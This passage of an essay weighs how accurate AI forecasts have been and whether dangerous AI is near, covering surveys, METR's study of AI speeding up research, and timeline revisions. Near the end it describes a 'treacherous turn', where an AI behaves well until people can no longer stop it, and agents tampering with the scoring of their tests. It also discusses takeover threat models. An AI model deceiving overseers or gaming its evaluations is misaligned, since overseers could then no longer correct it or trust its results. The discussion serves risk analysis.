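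In his 2014 essay, Brooks relied on another of their findings, that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's. That finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column recording how each person reached the prediction, and treated the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts. That label seems to have meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained intuition, so experts who gave reasons were counted as non-experts. At least five people, including I. J. Good and Brooks, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same name, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding of the data.

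Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive. She and her colleagues had sorted the forecasters by occupation, and Armstrong redid his count using those groups.

| | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
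| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The cluster still appears in the new count, but it looks weaker. In the original count, 36% of all predictions fell within a ten-year window, while in the new one the same share spans about fifteen years. The groups also differ a good deal, but the numbers are tiny. The 54% figure for AGI researchers represents seven people out of about thirteen.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the 65 predictions left after the group removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries. Forecasters before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead. The six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, all falling below the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time.

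Those early forecasters were probably not typical. AI Impacts found that people who volunteer public predictions name dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys, perhaps because people who expect AI sooner are keener to say so. In the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions in that period. Most of his respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Their forecast was correct over about forty years, though it is easier to be right that AI won't arrive by a given date than to predict when it will.

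AI Impacts' overview *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) found only weak evidence that people favour dates about twenty years away, and little evidence that a bias was the cause. The joke that AI is always twenty years away has some truth to it, but it can't be used to judge whether the next twenty-year forecast will fail.

### Milestones that came early

Forecasts about smaller steps are a better test, because they can come true as well as fail. In 2016 Grace and others asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of a list of specific tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the results, gave two reasons to hope the forecasts would be accurate. First, although single breakthroughs are unpredictable, progress over many years in fields such as genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular. Second, the average of many people's predictions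 tends to be more accurate than one person's prediction.

The researchers expected AI to manage many of the tasks within a decade. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates they predicted with the years when AI succeeded.

| Task | Forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
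| Give good answers to questions with no definite right answer | 2026 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |

Four of these tasks took five or six years instead of the expected ten. None was more than a year late, but the selection favours early arrivals because it leaves out tasks that AI had not yet managed. When Asterisk published the table, AI had not written a song good enough for the US Top 40 or worked out the physics of a complex virtual world, both of which the researchers expected by 2026.

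AI seems to have progressed faster than researchers forecast on some video games and slower on others. The researchers' median answer gave AI a 10% chance of mastering Atari games by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Grace judged in *Atari early* in 2020 that AI could probably do it already. The researchers also gave even odds that AI would match people at Angry Birds within four years, but it did not. The organisers of an Angry Birds contest for AI programs had cited the survey as pressure to do better.

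Levermore (2023) scored the whole list in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. He first gave the experts a Brier score of 0.19, then revised it to 0.21 after changing his verdicts on two tasks. The experts did only slightly better than a forecaster who always said 50%, who would have scored 0.25. Levermore warned that some of his verdicts were subjective, and that accuracy on these questions might not carry over to longer-range ones. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers, who gave several further milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028, so the main test of those forecasts is still to come.

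Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI, allow forecasts to be scored more precisely. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two of them: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", meaning that the forecasters had thought scores that high very unlikely. By the second year machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also describes underestimates of progress, but reports that the experts' were even larger than the forecasters'.

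### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of them were known. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

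| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for Olympiad gold gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible, and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters on all four outcomes, but they still thought each one unlikely. Much the same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so a forecaster who misjudged it on one question was likely to misjudge it on the others.

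The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, sixty times the real figure. Both groups underestimated progress in software but overestimated progress in equipment that somebody has to build and pay for, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general.

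Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate, as the institute also reports in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Individuals in both groups did far better than educated members of the public but did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, though still not clearly better than extending the trend.

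The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose views about the distant future deserve more trust. But the correlations between near-term accuracy and beliefs about risks by 2100, including the risk from AI, were all close to zero, so neither sceptics nor the people they disagree with can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. The test was weak because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and someone who is good at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have no special insight into machine intelligence. More answers are due in 2030.

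### Eighteen months of being too slow

The most recent large check of AI forecasts is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of falling for the AI companies' hype. He later scored his own predictions and other people's, partly using forecasts made for a Forecasting Research Institute panel he joined in August 2025.

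| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
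| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Solution published in September 2026 |

Todd's forecast of 32% for FrontierMath was higher than most people's, but AI reached the 97% he expected in 2030 more than three years early. The forecast in the last row missed by more. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. The researchers' median date for this was about 28 years later, and Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google,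 was one of the few people who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd traces his errors to two habits. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on an exponential curve it is as big as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. After two and a half years it is 64%, but someone who adds two points every six months expects only 12%. The doubling has to slow as the score nears 100%, so projecting a score this way works only in the middle of the climb.

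Company leaders' forecasts have been better than their reputation suggests. Todd found them slightly too optimistic, and thought that anyone who took a six-month prediction from one of them to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. The run of misses on AI Forecast Ledger seems to conflict with this, but both could hold if most of those predictions were late rather than wrong. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought wildly fast, underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, AI has progressed 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

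Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he has an interest in showing that his 2025 article was not hype. He does report some less favorable results. His own guess for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. He and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he agrees that there has been none.

### Robots and cars

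On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up well and that, if anything, he had been too optimistic.

Brooks has a strong case on cars. He keeps a list of twenty predictions that industry executives had made by 2017 about when cars would drive themselves. None of the eighteen that had come due by the end of 2025 had come true. Brooks had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in fifty of the hundred biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, was in five at the end of 2025 and had promised five more for 2026. In the summer of 2026, Brooks marked that prediction correct eighteen months early in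 *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in a single year. He is very likely right, although the date has not passed.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 helps explain why this is slow. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person at headquarters to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions. A situation this rare would hardly change a car's average score on a driving test, but a company has to handle it before it can run a large taxi service.

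Robotics has progressed even more slowly. Brooks predicted that it would be 2025 at the earliest before anyone demonstrated a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, and 2026 at the earliest for one that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps. Nobody has done either, even in a laboratory. He had hoped for faster progress because he thinks ageing populations will badly need machines that can help with care.

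His marking is open to objections. A "no earlier than" prediction counts as correct even if the event never happens, so it is unlikely to fail in a slow field. The results also depend on definitions. He had predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi in a big city would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but he didn't count it, because remote staff help the cars and passengers can't always choose where to get out. Yet he agreed to count such services towards his fifty-city prediction. To his credit, this made that prediction harder to pass, but the same rule would leave the 2032 prediction close to failure.

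Brooks was also generous to himself about language models. In 2018 he expected a "next big thing" beyond deep learning to arrive between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. But as he explains, these models are built from deep neural networks, so they are better described as deep learning's biggest success than as what came after it.

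None of this tests his 2014 claim that malevolent AI is centuries away. He has shown good judgement about machines that must cope with stairs, parcels and traffic, but most of the tasks on which forecasters underestimated AI involve none of these.

### Scores, deployment and work

Forecasts of benchmark scores have been the least reliable, even a year or two ahead. Nearly all the errors since 2021 have been underestimates, which helps a little, because forecasters can correct for it. Todd did so at the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were better. But forecasters who know their guesses run low still don't know how much to raise them, and the correction will mislead people if progress slows.

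Todd had expected a wide gap between AI's scores on problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and its ability to make new discoveries. In mathematics, that gap closed within months. But robots that perform well in polished demonstrations are still far from doing useful work in an unfamiliar home.

Software that anyone can open in a browser has spread and earned money faster than most forecasters expected. Vehicles, robots and hydrogen plants have arrived more slowly than their promoters promised, and often more slowly than neutral forecasters expected. Cautious forecasts have been more accurate for products that have to handle rare physical situations, satisfy regulators or wait for a factory to be built.

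Forecasts about AI's effect on work have been most accurate when they predicted little change. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have changed employment or national output very much, while Hinton was wrong about radiologists. Forecasts of little change are also the easiest to get right, since they follow the no-change rule that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat. That rule fails when things do change, and it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

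So the first premise is only partly true of AI. Near-term forecasts have been fairly good about the economy and machines in the physical world, but poor about what AI systems can do, which a government would most need to know to judge whether the next model could help someone build a weapon. That doesn't make long-range forecasts any better, because very few of them have reached their target dates, and anyone who misjudges the next two years of progress has little reason to be confident about the next fifty.

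## Is dangerous AI still fifty or a hundred years away?

For his book of interviews *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the futurist Martin Ford asked leading figures in AI by what year there would be an even chance of AGI. The eighteen who answered gave an average of 2099. Brooks said 2200 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029. The third sceptical premise, that malevolent AI is fifty to a hundred years away or more, was therefore close to ordinary expert opinion in 2018. The best-known estimates from late 2026 range from 2027 to 2040, though they are for different achievements.

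### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Much of the recent shift stems from one report. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, figures on staff and computing power, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

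According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR tracked an index that combines scores from many tests. The index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that help from AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

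The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the tests, and falls to 1.4 with models from other companies included. Many of the tests have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

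Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of AI progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. In Cotra's model, capability is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so their growth rates add up. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four without faster growth in computing power would require three units from software, three times as much as before. If software already supplied two thirds of the progress, software progress would have to speed up 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

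Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally:

software progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The two figures are surprisingly close, but every step in the calculation involves a guess, and squaring a number magnifies any error.

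If the speed-up keeps compounding, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some bottlenecks may appear only once research is moving much faster.

### The case for 2027

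The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published new forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the most bullish of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

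METR's findings were the biggest reason for the change. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then extended several recent trends to see when each would reach the level of a superhuman researcher.

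| Method | Date reached |
|---|---|
| Extend the improvement in AI's "research taste", or judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each extra point of capability brings | July or December 2027 |
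| Run their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The February date moves later if the runs must also match the smaller speed-up of May 2026. The five dates are close together, but they are not independent evidence, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report. One mistake in those figures could shift several dates at once.

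Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, estimates a little under a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, and worries that some people are overreacting. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028, because small changes in how fast progress accelerates make a large difference to the date. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

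All of these forecasts assume that AI will go from helping researchers to replacing them. By January 2026, AI was already increasingly integral to research at leading companies. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report that month on a workshop about automating this research, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) attributed only to "some observers" the view that full automation was on its way.

### Hinton, Bengio and Patel

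In 2016, Hinton declined to make predictions more than five years ahead. In May 2023, after leaving Google, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer did. He had noticed that language models contained far more knowledge than any one person, with far fewer connections than a brain, which suggested that they might have a better way of learning. Copies of a model can also share what each one learns, which people can do only slowly, by talking and writing.

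Bengio changed his mind in the same months, after the abilities of ChatGPT and its successor surprised him. In 2022 he had seen no scientific basis for predicting when superintelligence would come. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he and others had thought was decades or even centuries away, might be only a few years or a few decades off.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, shortened his forecast later and for a different reason. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason.

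Hinton and Bengio are worth listening to because they helped to invent the methods and had little to gain from alarm about them. But both were reacting to a new system that impressed them, and neither had a method for estimating a date from that reaction. Patel is generalising from mathematics, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right. This is also true of much of AI research, but mostly not of running a hospital or a government.

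### The case for later

Ege Erdil, a researcher who doubts that progress will be so sudden, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). He had argued on Patel's podcast in 2025 that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back even if researchers became much faster. If so, Cotra's square root gives labour too much weight. If software progress depended on the fourth root of labour instead, ten times the labour would speed it up by only 1.8 times, rather than 3.2. But this makes METR's estimate harder to explain, because a two- to threefold speed-up in software would have taken 16 to 81 times the labour, more than Anthropic's staff report.

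Erdil, who was arguing for longer timelines, still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert within about two years, before 2029.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a different case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They therefore predict slow change in society even with fast progress in the laboratory. AI100's 2026 panel also considered the limits of scaling (trying to improve AI by adding data and computing power), but its job was to assess progress rather than predict when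 AGI will arrive.

The best support for a date a century away comes from a late 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116. For every *task*, rather than every occupation, the date was 2047. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap probably reflects the wording more than any settled view about AI. The date for tasks was also thirteen years earlier than in a survey held a year before.

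Among prominent sceptics, Brooks comes closest to defending the old dates. In a list of predictions he published in 2018 and still scores, he expected no robot to seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He did not expect to live to see a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does. His reason is that machines cope badly with the physical world, and he has been right about that so far. But he defined his lifetime as ending in 2050 for scoring, so the second prediction covers only about another 25 years. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. He thought language models lacked an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. None of these predictions implies that AGI is fifty years away.

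| Who and when | What they are dating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | A little under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
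| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |
| Grace, Stewart and colleagues, late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Even odds by 2047 |
| Grace, Stewart and colleagues, late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | Even odds by 2116 |

### When a capable machine becomes a dangerous one

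None of these dates is a date for catastrophe. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when AI gains a particular ability, when it changes the physical world, when people can no longer alter the outcome, and when AI is visibly in charge. These could be months or decades apart.

A model can be a warning about what comes next without being able to do great harm itself, as Anthropic's models show. The company's safety policy has a threshold that is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones. Yet METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*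 (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, while finding it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

To cause a catastrophe without anyone's help, a capable AI would also need a harmful goal and a way past the people trying to stop it. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2027, and a 10% chance that such a system, once it exists, will lead to catastrophe within five years. Together, these imply a 5% chance of catastrophe by that route. Someone who agrees about 2027 but thinks developers will almost certainly keep control might put it at 0.5%, and better evidence about the date would not settle their disagreement.

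Lifland and colleagues expect AI to become dangerous soon after it becomes capable. They don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make it pursue what its developers want. A company that used a misaligned one to build its successors could lose control of those too. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself takes a milder view, calling it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027.

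Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan point out that hospitals, courts and companies take years to change how they work, which is a reason to expect a longer gap. This is a good argument that effects on jobs and services will be slow, but it is less reassuring about an AI that does research inside the company that built it, because that AI can improve its successors without anyone else adopting it.

### How far to trust the dates

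Most of these estimates are for dates one to twenty years away, which is about the hardest range to forecast if the event is likely to happen within a few decades. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. They later added that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. These claims are consistent because most of the probability can fall after the most likely year.

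According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI better than the companies' best engineers slipped to 2029 during 2025, and his co-author Eli Lifland's slipped to roughly 2032. Kokotajlo cited better models and slightly slower progress than expected. Gary Marcus, who had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science", celebrated the delay in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled.

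AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later they revised their forecasts sharply.

Marcus was right that a precise date deserved little trust, but the postponement was not evidence for a date fifty years away. Forecasters ought to change their minds when they learn something, and publishing each revision lets other people check them. The size of the November revision is more of a problem, because an outcome that Kokotajlo's model gave less than a 4% chance seems to have happened within three months. Either he was unlucky or the model was overconfident. If later work finds that the true speed-up at Anthropic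 is nearer 1.4 than 1.9, the dates may well move back again.

The scenario's other predictions have had mixed results. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the progression from automated programming to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But if METR's estimate is right, AI's contribution to research is now five months ahead of the scenario. These measures disagree by a year or two, which is too small a difference to have much bearing on the claim that AGI is fifty years away.

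Doubting the forecasters is not enough to support that claim. Suppose a sceptic gives them only a one-in-four chance of being right about the next few years, and otherwise expects no AGI before 2076. The sceptic's best guess is still "at least fifty years", but they also accept a 25% chance of AGI within the next few years. To make that chance small, they need a reason to think that AI research will be hard to automate. Brooks's evidence about stairs and parcels doesn't provide one, because most software design is done on a computer.

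## Whether a distant and uncertain danger justifies work now

The fourth sceptical premise is that nobody can do much about dangerous AI yet. Knowing when the danger will arrive isn't enough to tell whether this is true. If a defence takes fifty years to build, a danger fifty years away calls for work today. But even a danger five years away may not call for any if nobody knows what would help.

### The lead-time argument

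Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), argues that nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Governments would start an emergency project at once, because they couldn't know how long a defence would take. When to start therefore depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long a defence takes to develop. If the asteroid is fifty years away and a way to deflect it takes forty years to develop, work must start within ten years.

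TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells another of Russell's comparisons, in which an alien civilisation emails humanity to say "we shall arrive in 30–50 years" and gets an out-of-office reply.

Both comparisons make the case for early work look easier than it is, since both assume that something is coming. The astronomers also know when the asteroid will arrive and roughly what would stop it. The aliens' email gives only a rough date, and it is hard to say what anyone should do on receiving it. Ng made that last complaint about evil AI when he compared it to overpopulation on Mars.

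Scott Alexander set out a fuller argument in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work*, published on Slate Star Codex in 2015:

1. If humanity survives, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above human level.
3. Such an AI will eventually be so powerful that our existence depends on whether its goals match ours.
4. Research done now can improve the chances of getting those goals right.
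5. If so, people should probably start now, since it would be unwise to wait until the need is obvious.

Alexander was more than 95% confident of each of the first three steps but only about 50% confident of the last two, which Ng and other sceptics deny. He thought this was enough to justify some work because so little was being spent on AI risk. By his reckoning, the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from a single fight as had been spent on it in all of history.

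### What delay costs

Suppose that dangerous AI has a 1% chance of arriving each year, and that making it safe takes fifteen years of work. If the work starts now, there is a 14% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁵) that the danger arrives before the work is finished. If the work starts in twenty years, it finishes in thirty-five, and that chance rises to 30%. The delay roughly doubles the risk, even though there is an 82% chance that the danger does not arrive during those twenty years.

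This assumes that a year of work is worth the same whenever people do it. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, thought in 2014 that specific research done then might easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. If work in the first twenty years is worth a tenth as much as later work, those years achieve as much as two later ones, and the remaining thirteen years of work last until year 33.

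| | Unprepared if work starts now | Unprepared if work starts in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| All work counts in full | 14% | 30% |
| Work in the first 20 years counts for half | 22% | 30% |
| Work in the first 20 years counts for a tenth | 28% | 30% |
| A crash programme does it all in 5 years | 5% | 22% |

In the third row, twenty years of effort lower the risk by only about one and a half percentage points. Whether that is worth paying for depends on what happens to an unprepared world. If being unprepared led to human extinction one time in ten, the effort would lower the chance of extinction by about 0.15 percentage points, equivalent to 12 million lives out of eight billion. That seems to justify almost any research budget, but nobody has measured the inputs to this calculation.

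Whether to start work now also depends on how the risk changes over time. If AI needs four hard breakthroughs in sequence, each with a 2% chance per year, it has only about a 0.5% chance of arriving within thirty-five years. Waiting twenty years would then do very little harm. So Brooks's view that a malevolent machine needs several separate inventions is a better reason to wait than Ng's remark that he didn't know where to start.

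A clear warning could also make waiting safe if it came early enough. Suppose the work takes fifteen years, the warning has a 1% chance of appearing each year, and the danger follows a fixed time later. If that gap is at least fifteen years, people who wait for the warning will always finish in time. If it is five years, they will always finish ten years late, while people who start now will be late only if the warning comes within the next ten years, a chance of just under 10%.

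### Would anyone see it coming?

Expert opinion can become outdated quickly, as it did in nuclear physics. Slate Star Codex quotes Russell's account of Ernest Rutherford confidently saying that nobody would ever find a feasible way to extract atomic energy. Less than twenty-four hours later, Leo Szilárd thought of the neutron chain reaction. But the first atomic bomb exploded nearly twelve years after that, so governments had some time between the idea and the weapon.

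Alexander's deeper worry was that experience with weaker machines would mislead people about more capable ones. His example was heroin, which affects rats much as it affects people. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to give animals a defence against it but never did, because until recently no animal was clever enough to make pure heroin. The kind of brain that works well in rats became dangerous in humans once they could make the drug.

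An AI might go wrong in the same way. If its goal is to cure cancer, its best method while people can still switch it off is to develop medicines, because people will support that. It may have quicker methods that people would hate, once nobody can stop it. Nick Bostrom calls this change a "treacherous turn", and testing the AI beforehand would not reveal it. David McAllester, by contrast, expected early general AI to be safe and to provide an excellent test bed for methods of keeping later systems friendly.

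So far, the evidence mostly favours McAllester. Gray Swan found that agents far from superintelligent already tamper with the scoring of their tests, so developers can study the fault in systems they can still switch off. Alexander had thought that an AI as clever as a dog would not learn to tamper with its own reward and that even a human-level one might not, so the problem could stay hidden until it was too late. The finding doesn't rule out a treacherous turn, though, because Bostrom was worried about an agent that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

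Alexander's other reason for not relying on later tests was that AI might go from human level to far beyond it within days or months, which would leave researchers hardly any time to study the first human-level systems. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research makes such a rapid advance less remote than it seemed in 2015.

### Which work to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked which kinds of work lose value when done too early. He compared looking into the future to being nearsighted. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then find that a different part of AI mattered more, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. People who wait until the danger is closer can see it more clearly and waste less effort.

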